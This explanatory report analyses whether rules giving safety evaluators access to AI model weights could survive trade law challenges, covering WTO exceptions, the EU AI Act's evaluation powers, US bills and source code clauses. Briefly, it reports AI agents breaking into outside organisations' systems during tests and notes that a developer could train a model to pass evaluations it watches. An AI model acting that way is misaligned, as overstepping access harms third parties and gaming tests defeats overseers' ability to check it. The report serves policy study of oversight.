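# Could a Rule Requiring Access to AI Model Weights for Safety Testing Survive a Trade Law Challenge?

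## How does trade law judge a safety rule?

Trade agreements are treaties in which governments promise one another to limit their restrictions on foreign goods, services and companies. The original concern was tariffs, but a safety rule can keep a foreign product off the market just as effectively, so the promises also cover domestic regulation. The treaties contain exceptions that let a government depart from a promise in order to protect health, public order and certain other interests. A dispute over a safety rule mostly depends on whether the rule breaks a promise and, if it does, whether the government can meet the conditions of an exception.

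Governments have so far fought these disputes over things like asbestos, cigarettes and online gambling. Some governments now claim the power to inspect the internals of advanced AI models, and no tribunal has judged a rule of that kind. The earlier rulings are the best available guide, but they apply only by analogy.

### What the regulator would be asking to see

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, a program runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output improves. Nobody writes the weights or can read them the way a programmer reads an instruction, but together with the model's code they determine how it behaves. Developers guard the weights closely because anyone who has a copy of them and the code, along with enough computing power, can run the model without the developer's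 help or knowledge.

Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write. For an AI model, it includes the program that trained the model and the program that loads and runs the finished weights. The second program can be a few hundred lines long, while the weights it loads fill hundreds of gigabytes.

An evaluator is a government body, or an outside expert acting for one, that tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Evaluators can work with more or less of this material. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and sees only the outputs, much as a paying customer does. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect or alter the weights and the model's internal states, which are the intermediate values it computes between input and output. For instance, the evaluator could briefly retrain a model to find out whether it has a capability that it does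 not normally show. The evaluator can do this work on the developer's own machines, so white-box access does not require handing over a copy.

### Which agreements bind whom

Trade agreements bind states, so a company cannot breach one and normally cannot enforce one. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the main global agreements and hears disputes only between its members. A WTO brochure describes these as governments and "separate customs territories" (Hong Kong is one). The US Commerce Department's guide to the *WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding* says American exporters "must work through their own governments". An AI developer that objected to a foreign rule on access to its weights would therefore have to persuade its home government to bring the case. That government would not need to show any specific legal or economic interest of its own. The case would go to a panel,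 the tribunal of first instance, which can find a breach and recommend a change but cannot strike down a national law. A government that ignores the recommendation may face trade sanctions.

Four WTO agreements matter for a technology rule. The United Nations' chart *Legal Structure of the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* places two of them under trade in goods. These are the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which sets rules for mandatory technical requirements for products. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, and the agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) covers patents, copyright and trade secrets. According to the WTO brochure, members' complaints between 1995 and 2014 cited GATT 387 times and GATS only 23 times, so most of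 the case law on safety exceptions concerns physical goods.

Hundreds of regional and bilateral trade agreements exist alongside the WTO agreements. Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, reports that a University of Lucerne database held 477 agreements in September 2025, of which 142 had a chapter on digital trade or e-commerce. There were also nine stand-alone digital economy agreements. Governments' promises not to demand software source code appear in these newer treaties, not in the WTO agreements. Each treaty has its own parties and dispute procedure, so a rule can be lawful under GATS and still breach a regional agreement.

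GATT's general exceptions apply only to obligations in "this Agreement", meaning GATT itself, so the drafters of later treaties have had to copy the wording or incorporate it by reference. ASEAN's *General and Security Exceptions* (2025), a new chapter for the Southeast Asian goods agreement, repeats the opening of the GATT text almost word for word. According to Maciel, most regional agreements do not make clear whether WTO rulings on the original text also apply, although panels could still use those rulings as an aid to interpretation. Under the Korea–Australia agreement, panels must follow WTO interpretations wherever the obligations are substantially identical. Under most other regional agreements, a government could cite WTO case law as persuasive but not binding authority.

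### The questions a panel asks, in order

Panels take the questions in a settled order, and the burden of proof shifts from one side to the other partway through. The side with the burden must first make a prima facie case, which means offering enough evidence and argument to win the point if the other side does not respond. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden loses the point.

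The complaining government must first show that the trade agreement covers the rule. GATS can apply to any government measure that affects trade in services, directly or indirectly. A source code clause is narrower, and a panel would have to decide at this stage whether "source code" includes a model's weights.

The complainant must then prove a breach, and how hard that is depends on the promise. National treatment is the promise to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones. A complainant would struggle to show that a rule breaches it if the rule burdens all developers equally, in practice as well as on paper. A source code clause involves no such comparison, so demanding code breaches it even if the regulator treats all developers alike. Under GATS, the duty not to favour one foreign country's suppliers over another's applies to services generally, but national treatment and market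 access apply only in the sectors that a government has agreed to open. If the complainant fails to prove a breach, the regulating government wins without needing an exception.

If a rule breaches a clause, the panel checks whether the clause itself contains an exception. Maciel calls these vertical exceptions, to distinguish them from horizontal ones that apply across a whole agreement or chapter. Governments add them, Maciel explains, because the general exceptions have proved so hard to use. A government that relies on an exception ordinarily has to prove that it applies, but if the wording limits the obligation itself, the complainant has to show that the limit doesn't cover the rule. In the TBT Agreement, for example, the duty not to restrict trade more than necessary is part of the obligation, so the complainant has to show that a rule breaches it. No tribunal has settled who has the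 burden of proof under the source code clauses.

The general exceptions come in only after that, and the regulating government has to raise them. A 1991 GATT panel on American tuna restrictions, whose report the member governments never adopted, observed that panels do not examine these exceptions unless a party invokes them. It added that a government may invoke them without conceding that it has broken any rule. The WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions*, an index of the GATT article's text and early case law, traces the burden of proof to a 1984 panel on Canadian investment rules. That panel held that Canada, as the party invoking the exception, had to show that its measure was necessary.

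In *US – Gambling* (2005), Antigua's challenge to American bans on remote betting, the WTO's Appellate Body gave the fullest account of how the burden works. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels until it lost its quorum in December 2019, described a "two-tier analysis". On the first tier, the government must show that its measure serves one of the listed interests and is closely enough linked to it, which for most safety-related grounds means that the measure is "necessary". The panel weighs the importance of the aim, the measure's contribution to it and the harm to trade, and then compares possible alternatives. The complainant must propose a specific alternative, and the government must then show why it is not reasonably available. The government does not have to rule out every possible alternative in advance, a burden the Appellate Body called impracticable and often impossible.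 A regulator could therefore defend a demand for model weights without first ruling out every other kind of test. If the complainant proposed black-box testing, the regulator would have to show why it was not a reasonably available alternative.

A measure that clears the first tier is only provisionally justified. The government must still show that it satisfies the chapeau, the opening paragraph of the general exceptions, which forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. The drafters added this paragraph in 1946, after the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg complained that countries often misused animal and plant health rules to protect their own producers indirectly. The first tier concerns the measure's content, while the chapeau concerns how the government applies it. Japan's trade ministry, METI, points out that a government that fails the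 first tier therefore has to revise the measure, while one that fails only the chapeau can keep it and change how it is applied. Maciel finds that governments frequently prove necessity but then often fail the chapeau.

### What the general exceptions cover

The general exceptions for goods are in GATT Article XX, and those for services are in Article XIV of GATS, an annex to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. Only three of Article XX's ten grounds plausibly bear on a technology safety rule, and each has a counterpart in GATS.

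| | GATT Article XX (goods) | GATS Article XIV (services) |
|---|---|---|
| Morals and order | (a) Measures necessary to protect public morals | (a) Public morals, and also measures necessary to maintain public order |
| Life and health | (b) Measures necessary to protect the life or health of people, animals or plants | (b) The same |
| Enforcement of other laws | (d) Measures necessary to make people obey laws that are themselves consistent with GATT, for example on customs, patents, copyright or deceptive practices | (c) Measures necessary to make people obey laws that are themselves consistent with GATS, for example on fraud, privacy or safety |
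| Chapeau | No arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where "the same conditions" prevail; no disguised restriction on trade | Almost the same, but with "like conditions" |

GATS, unlike GATT, explicitly allows exceptions to maintain public order, but a footnote limits them to cases of a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A government that feared AI-assisted attacks on its power grid, for example, could invoke this exception, but it would have to show that the threat was serious enough.

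GATS Article XIV(c) mentions safety, but it excuses only measures that are necessary to secure compliance with a separate safety law, which must itself be consistent with GATS. A government that used this ground to defend a demand for weights would have to identify a separate duty for the access rule to enforce, such as a ban on releasing models that give practical help with building weapons. It would also have to show that it needed the weights to find out whether developers were obeying that duty. The corresponding list in GATT does not mention safety, but this probably matters little, because the word "including" introduces the list in both articles, so the laws named are only examples.

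Despite the remaining differences in wording, the Appellate Body found in *US – Gambling* that the two articles are similar enough in language and structure for earlier decisions on GATT Article XX to be relevant to GATS. Rulings about imported goods can therefore inform a case about a model that its developer offers as an online service.

### The asbestos ban, step by step

France banned asbestos from 1 January 1997, with narrow, temporary exemptions for uses that had no safer substitute. Canada, which exported chrysotile (white asbestos), challenged the ban at the WTO. The panel decided that the ban itself fell outside the TBT Agreement. The Appellate Body reversed that finding in the WTO's *European Communities* (2001) report and treated the decree as a single technical regulation, but it did not rule on Canada's TBT claims because it lacked an adequate basis to decide them. The panel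 had also found that asbestos and its substitutes, such as cellulose and glass fibres, were "like products", and that France was therefore treating the imported product worse than a domestic equivalent. The Appellate Body reversed this too, because Canada had to prove likeness and had offered no evidence about consumers' tastes, which it had argued were irrelevant.

That ended the claim of breach, but the Appellate Body also reviewed the panel's findings on the health exception in Article XX(b). The European Communities, defending the French ban, bore the burden of proof, and both tribunals held that they had met it. The evidence showed a risk to human life, and Canada's proposed alternative, the "controlled use" of asbestos, would not have achieved France's aim of halting asbestos-related disease. The WTO's one-page summary of the case, *EC – Asbestos*, records that the panel also found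 that the ban met the conditions of the chapeau, and that Canada did not appeal this finding. Because no breach remained, France would have kept its ban even if the exception had failed.

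## Which rules demand access to weights or code?

The European Union has the clearest power already in force to demand access to weights or code. In the United States, two bills before Congress would give outsiders access to the largest developers' material, several states have passed narrower laws, and the federal government runs an officially voluntary testing scheme. How trade law treats these rules will depend on who sees the weights, whether a copy leaves the developer and whether the developer must delay a model's release.

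### The EU's power to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It has separate rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 92 lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), evaluate such a model on either of two grounds. The office may check whether a developer is meeting its obligations, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models, for instance to public health or security. Such an investigation is most likely to follow an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists, but the office can open one without an alert.

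For either purpose the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets other software send a model inputs and receive its outputs, so the power covers black-box access as well as deeper forms. The request must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards.

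Article 92 does not mention weights. They appear in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how evaluations work and took effect on 10 August 2026. The regulation in effect provides for full white-box access. Its Article 2 contains a non-exhaustive list that names source code and model weights separately, along with the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it. Evaluators can receive every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must also ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

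The Commission cannot demand full access by default, however. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and a formal decision must specify the components, the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. A developer could also argue in EU courts that weights fall outside Article 92, because an implementing regulation may add detail to an act but cannot extend it. That argument looks weak, since Article 92 refers broadly to "further appropriate technical means and tools" and gives source code only as an example.

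The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. There is good reason for this, since a developer that could watch the tests could train its model to pass them. But a developer would also normally use those logs to notice someone copying its weights, so switching them off increases the developer's risk.

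The regulation does not specify where the weights must stay. The phrase "access to" and the mention of hosting infrastructure suggest that evaluators would work on the developer's machines. But the list of permitted forms of access is open-ended, and no provision forbids the Commission from asking for a copy. A developer that receives a request for access would have to check the individual decision to find out where the weights would be held.

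### Who the evaluators are and what they must keep secret

The Commission can do the testing itself or appoint outside experts. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the Act's scientific panel or through ordinary procurement. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous twelve months. Each expert declares any interests. The developer can object to a particular expert in writing but has no veto.

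The AI Act's secrecy provisions and the EU treaty article on professional secrecy both require experts to keep what they see confidential. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether that person has, or can use, adequate information security protocols. It may dismiss an expert who fails to maintain them. The regulation sets no technical standard for protecting weights, such as a rule that evaluators work only on computers cut off from the internet.

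The protection is somewhat weaker once the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine. It may then decide that material a company regards as confidential is not confidential, or that an overriding interest justifies disclosing it. The company has one week to object. If it does, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the material. The rule covers documents and other information in the case file, so it could in principle apply to source code or test results the Commission had collected, although disclosure of weights is hard to imagine.

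A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and the Act applies whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings. If it makes an initial finding that a developer has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the EU market.

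### Has the Commission used the power?

The Commission has not announced any demand for weights or code. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The Commission can use such a request to obtain answers and documents, but not access to the model itself.

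The most serious cases so far concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). In December a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which quotes the spokesperson, adds that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. If the Commission finds the replies insufficient too, it will have met the condition for a compliance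 evaluation under *Article 92*.

Some groups want it to take that step. In an open letter, three civil society organisations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where needed, market removal and fines (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office is still collecting views on how close access should work. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, announces a January 2027 workshop on evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's models, systems and staff. Its questions include which access is appropriate and how long it should last.

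ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 2026, three months after the company released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). But Article 92 gives its power to the Commission, not ENISA, so this access is not a precedent for a compulsory demand.

It is also unclear whether the power covers unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Stan nevertheless says the Commission can evaluate models before release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models never released publicly, while the lawyers in Constantin's account think the research exemption puts testing out of reach. If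 the lawyers are right, the Commission would usually have to wait until a model was on the market before asking to see its weights.

### Source code of high-risk systems

Article 74(13) of the AI Act contains a second, narrower access power. It lets the national authorities that police product safety see the source code of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. An authority can see the code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has either exhausted testing and auditing based on the developer's data and documentation or found them insufficient.

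This makes access to code a last resort. Article 92 similarly requires the Commission to ask for information before it checks compliance, but not before it investigates systemic risk. Article 74(13) covers only source code, so an authority that wanted to examine the weights of a high-risk system would need another legal basis.

### Bills in the US Congress

The furthest-reaching bill is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced as S. 2938. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in US domestic or foreign commerce would have to take part, so the bill would also reach foreign companies that serve American customers. On request, developers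 would have to provide whatever the programme needs, which may include the underlying code, training data and model weights.

A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system, including by publishing it as open source. The fine for a violation would be at least $1,000,000 a day, with no upper limit. The bill provides for classified testing but contains no specific duty to protect the material the department collects and no limit on how long the department may keep it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill tracker, lists the bill's latest action as its referral to a Senate committee in September 2025.

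The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced as H.R. 9925, would rely on private verifiers instead. The Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, and each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would assess whether the company's safety framework, governance and safeguards keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level, and would report at least every six months.

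Developers would have to give their verifier "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and all other information reasonably necessary for the work. The access clause does not mention weights. The bill defines "model weight" but uses the term mainly in provisions on cybersecurity and weight theft. A verifier could argue that weights are "systems" or necessary information. That argument would be stronger if the verifier needed to run its own white-box tests than if it were only reviewing the company's procedures.

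A developer could impose security protocols on the verifier if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential information. The verifier would have to disclose in its report any material limit on its access. For a separate annual audit, which covers more developers, the bill expressly lets the developer ban copying and require auditors to work on its premises. The government would see unredacted reports and supporting materials on request. Weights would therefore normally stay with the developer.

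Violating the access duty could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

### State laws and the voluntary federal scheme

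In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. An audit duty does not by itself give a regulator access to weights, because an auditor can check many of a company's safety practices from documents and interviews. California and New York rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risks, and its sponsors' summary names all three states' laws as targets.

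A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme involves weights, because the government has not disclosed what kind of access its testers receive. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that officials were still withholding details in early November.

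The table leaves out the voluntary scheme and the state laws and compares the compulsory powers.

| | EU: Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755 (law) | EU: Article 74(13) (law) | US: S. 2938 (bill) | US: FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must give access | Developers of general-purpose models | Developers of high-risk systems | Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
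| To whom | The Commission or its experts | National authorities | The Secretary of Energy | A licensed private verifier |
| When | After a decision in the individual case | After a reasoned request, as a last resort | On request | Throughout the assessment, with reports at least every six months |
| Where the weights stay | Not specified | Covers source code only | Apparently with the government, once it asks for them | Weights not named; developer may set security protocols |
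| Penalty for refusal | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million | Set by each member state | At least $1 million a day and no deployment | Up to $1 million a day |

### The inspection rule and the deposit rule

Real laws combine features that trade law treats differently, and some laws leave important details open. This report therefore uses two simplified hypothetical rules to examine these features separately. Both rules apply the same written terms to domestic and foreign developers, and their only purpose is to test models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour.

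Under the inspection rule, a regulator may order the developer of a particular model to let an evaluator examine its weights and source code on the developer's own systems. The regulator must give reasons for each order. The evaluator can run, inspect and temporarily alter the model, but may not take a copy away and must keep what it learns confidential. A developer that refuses faces a fine. The rule is a simplified version of the EU's power over general-purpose models. It keeps the weights on the developer's systems, which the EU regulation does not guarantee, and leaves out the power to switch off logging.

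Under the deposit rule, which is hypothetical, no developer may release a model in the regulating country until it has given an evaluator there a copy of the model's weights. The regulator does not need to suspect a problem or decide case by case. The rule formally demands only weights, but in practice the developer would also have to hand over the software that runs them, or explain the model's design in enough detail for the evaluator to write its own. Once the evaluator has a working copy, the safety of the developer's secrets depends on the evaluator's security.

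S. 2938 falls between the inspection rule and the deposit rule. A developer has to provide its weights only when the government asks, as under the inspection rule. But as under the deposit rule, the government appears to receive the weights themselves, and a developer that refuses cannot release its system. If the Secretary of Energy asked every developer for its weights before release, the bill would work almost exactly like the deposit rule.

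## Does a ban on demanding source code cover model weights?

Source code clauses began as a defence against forced technology transfer, which means requiring a foreign company to hand over its know-how as a condition of entering a market. A company that shows its code to a ministry or a local business partner may later face a competitor that uses it. According to *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade*, the United States took up the issue because its large technology companies saw the "forced transfer" of software and source code as a business obstacle. American negotiators put a ban on such demands into the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), signed in 2016, and the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), concluded in 2018. The United States withdrew from the TPP before it took effect, and the remaining countries adopted the text as the CPTPP.

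*USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, notes that negotiators finalised USMCA before generative AI reached the mass market. A tribunal would have to apply wording meant for ordinary software to model weights, which the drafters of those early clauses probably never discussed.

### What the clauses prohibit

The five clauses in the table all bar a government from requiring "the transfer of, or access to" source code. Because of the word "access", they can apply even when a regulator reads the code on the developer's own machines and never takes a copy. None of the five defines source code.

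| | CPTPP Art. 14.17 | USMCA Art. 19.16 | EU–UK Art. 207 | EU–Singapore Art. 11 | EU–India Art. 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | In force | In force | Published in February 2026; not final until signed |
| Which software | Mass-market only, and not software for critical infrastructure | No such limit | No such limit | No such limit | No mass-market limit, but governments may require access to code used for critical infrastructure |
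| Algorithms | Not mentioned | Covered if "expressed in that source code" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Which demands | Only as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | The same | Any demand | Only as a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use | The same |

Each clause protects only software owned by a person or company from another party to the same agreement. The United States is not a party to the CPTPP or the three EU agreements in the table, so they don't protect software owned by American companies, which include many of the leading developers. If the Commission demanded source code from OpenAI or Anthropic, as its new regulation allows, none of these clauses would apply unless a company from a partner country, such as a British subsidiary, owned the code. USMCA does bind the United States, so it would limit a law like S. 2938, but only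 for software that Canadians or Mexicans own.

The CPTPP limits its ban on demanding source code to mass-market software, in text quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015), so the ban might not cover every AI model. A chatbot open to any subscriber looks like mass-market software, but a model built for one bank, or so far released only to selected partners, might not qualify. Government summaries can leave out this limit. Global Affairs Canada's *What does the CPTPP mean for electronic commerce?* tells businesses simply that member countries may not demand access to their source code.

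The EU–UK clause, reproduced in Travers Smith's *Digital Trade*, forbids any demand for source code, whatever the consequence of refusing. The other four forbid such demands only as a condition of doing business. The deposit rule clearly sets such a condition, since a developer must deposit its weights before it can release its model. The inspection rule is harder to classify because the order may arrive months after release, and a developer that refuses pays a fine but can keep selling. A regulator would call the fine a penalty, not a condition of sale. The complaining government would reply that a duty imposed on everyone who sells in the country is in effect a condition of selling there.

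The EU–Singapore *Agreement on digital trade* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the complainant some support. It permits regulators to make demands "either prior to or following" import or sale, and permission for later demands would hardly be needed if the ban didn't cover them. But drafters often add permissions out of caution, so this isn't decisive.

Another difficulty is that many developers keep their model on their own servers and sell access over the internet. A regulator could argue that such software is not imported, sold or used in its territory, because customers there buy only a service. This argument is weak, since a customer who types a question into a chatbot is using the software in the ordinary sense. The EU's 2026 agreement with Australia, reproduced on the World Trade Institute's *Australia* (2026) page, rules out this argument by stating that "software"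 includes software used to supply services. Its ban, like the EU–UK one, is also not limited to conditions of import or sale.

The exclusions for government-held information probably do not take the deposit rule outside the digital trade chapter altogether. The USMCA chapter, published in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), does not apply to information that a government holds, or to measures related to collecting it. The EU–Singapore and EU–India texts contain similar exclusions. Because the government holds the weights once a developer has deposited them, the deposit rule could be described as a measure for collecting government-held information. But that reading would exclude almost any demand that a regulator makes for its own use, and it would make USMCA's paragraph letting regulators obtain source code for specific investigations unnecessary.

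### The case that weights are not source code

Panels interpret trade agreements under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which they treat as a statement of customary law that binds even countries outside the convention. The article requires them to read a treaty's words in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. If the meaning is still unclear, Article 32 lets the panel look at the negotiating history.

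In ordinary usage, source code is text that programmers write and can read. Software engineers distinguish source code from the machine-readable program that a compiler generates from it. Weights are more like the compiled program, since an automatic process produces both and people can't easily read either.

The context supports the same reading. The clauses protect "the source code of software", so source code must be only one part of software, and weights could belong to a software product without being its source code. The USMCA chapter also uses broader terms elsewhere. It bars discrimination against "digital products", which include computer programs and other digitally encoded items, and it protects "information" that companies send across borders. The drafters could have used one of these terms in the source code article but chose a narrower one.

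Recent legislation, such as the EU's regulation on model evaluations and the FRONTIER Act, also uses a separate term for weights. These texts do not bind a panel, because they are later than most of the clauses and come from only one side, but they are good evidence of how lawmakers now use the words.

### The case that weights are covered

The opposing argument starts from the purpose of the clauses, which is to stop governments from extracting a company's technology. In a large AI model, most of the valuable technology is in the weights, and the program that runs them may be broadly similar to programs that anyone can download. A clause that protected the program but not the weights would protect the part that matters least to the developer.

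Treaty terms can also come to cover new technology. In *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), the WTO's Appellate Body held that China's promise to open "sound recording distribution services" covered music sold over the internet, because the terms were generic enough for their coverage to change over time. A complainant would argue that "source code" is similarly generic and now means whatever determines how a program behaves.

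The comparison is imperfect because a song sent over the internet is still a sound recording, whereas weights have never been source code. These agreements also have purposes other than secrecy. The EU–UK and EU–Singapore texts both reaffirm each side's right to regulate for safety. A panel can use a treaty's purpose to choose between plausible meanings of its words, but not to add a new item to the list.

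USMCA gives the complainant a stronger argument, because it also protects algorithms. It defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", which describes a trained model fairly well. To produce each word, the computer multiplies the input by a table of weights, applies a simple function, and repeats this on the result, layer by layer, until it reaches an output. Without the weights, the steps are incomplete and produce nothing useful.

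Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by multiplying income by 0.4 and subtracting debt multiplied by 0.6. If a programmer typed those two numbers into the program, they are part of its source code and of the algorithm expressed in it, but if a training program found them and saved them in a separate file, they are weights. The bank's computer performs the same calculation in both cases, so it seems odd for treaty protection to depend on which file holds the numbers.

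The regulator would answer that USMCA protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code". A large model's code instructs the computer to load the weights from a file and multiply by them, but it does not contain them. On this view the weights are data that the algorithm uses, as a tax program uses a table of rates. The bank example shows that the distinction between algorithm and data can be arbitrary in small cases, but the treaty bases it on what the code expresses.

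A footnote in the India–UK trade agreement extends protection to algorithms embedded in source code but not to the same algorithms expressed in other forms, such as documentation (Kushe, 2026, *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*). Weights would be easier to exclude under that wording, because they are at most another form of the algorithm. Kushe argues that the EU–India agreement, which has no such footnote, lets companies claim protection for their software's logic in any form. That seems doubtful, because the EU–India clause doesn't mention algorithms at all and so gives them no protection that a footnote would need to limit.

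The better reading is that weights fall outside "source code" in all five clauses. This is least certain under USMCA, where a panel could accept that the weights complete an algorithm that the code only outlines. No panel has decided the point. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, found no completed panel report under the USMCA digital chapter as of October 2026 and describes weights as "not expressly addressed".

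### The industry's request for a new commitment

The strongest sign that the industry does not rely on the present wording comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that represents Google and Meta. In November 2025, it sent the US Trade Representative proposals for the three USMCA governments' ongoing review of the agreement. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025) asked for a new AI annex in which the three countries would promise not to make companies disclose a model's weights before they can market an AI application. Another proposed promise refers to "weights or source code", as if they were different. The month before, according to Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026), the group had complained of forced disclosure of "source code, algorithms, model weights and training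 data", again listing weights separately.

CCIA's request for protection of weights is some evidence that USMCA does not already protect them. CCIA also urged the government to leave the digital trade chapter alone and to keep any additions few, so it probably would not have asked for a protection it thought it already had.

Lawyers, however, often ask for explicit wording to settle a doubtful point. In the same list, CCIA asked the governments to "confirm" that the existing digital trade rules apply to AI systems, so it did not regard those rules as irrelevant to AI. Its opinion also counts for little under the Vienna Convention, because a lobby group's filing is neither a later agreement nor consistent practice among the governments, either of which can guide a panel. The position would change if the United States formally proposed the new promise and Canada or Mexico refused it, since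 a panel might then treat the refusal as a sign that the governments saw weights as unprotected. ICPA had found no formal proposal on weights from any of the three governments.

On 22 July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky wrote to the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, to oppose the industry's campaign. In the letter, published by Rep. Schakowsky's office (2026), they argue that USMCA already makes it hard to regulate technology companies before harm occurs, because governments can demand code only during an investigation. They ask Greer to remove the source code protections from any revised agreement, and ask whether officials have discussed the secrecy of algorithms and source code with industry lobbyists.

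The letter describes the proposal as a bar on requesting information about how weights operate, which is broader than what CCIA asked for. CCIA's wording would forbid governments to make disclosure of the weights themselves a condition of marketing, but a regulator could still ask a developer to explain its model or provide test results. Warren and Schakowsky, like their opponents, describe protection for weights as an expansion of the present rules, though this would not bind a panel.

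### Do the newest agreements name weights?

Negotiators have had several recent chances to protect weights. The EU–Singapore agreement, which the EU published in January 2026, doesn't mention them, and neither does the source code article in the EU–Australia agreement. The EU–India text, finished in January 2026, is more telling because its drafters were evidently thinking about AI when they wrote the source code article, yet they protected only source code. In the version in *Digital Trade* (2026), from India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, a footnote on regulators' aims refers to "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence".

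The American agreements on reciprocal trade protect American companies directly. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) lists ten of them, with partners including Malaysia, Indonesia, Argentina and Taiwan. It has a heading for source code disclosure but none for weights. This is weak evidence that the agreements don't mention weights, since an article on source code or technology could still do so.

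Some of these agreements may cover weights without naming them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Malaysia promised in October 2025 not to compel American companies to transfer proprietary knowledge. A developer's secret weights fit that phrase much more easily than they fit "source code". If Malaysia adopted the deposit rule, the United States would have a strong argument that the rule compelled such a transfer. The inspection rule would be easier to defend because the evaluator looks at the weights on the developer's systems and takes no copy.

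### How the two test rules fare

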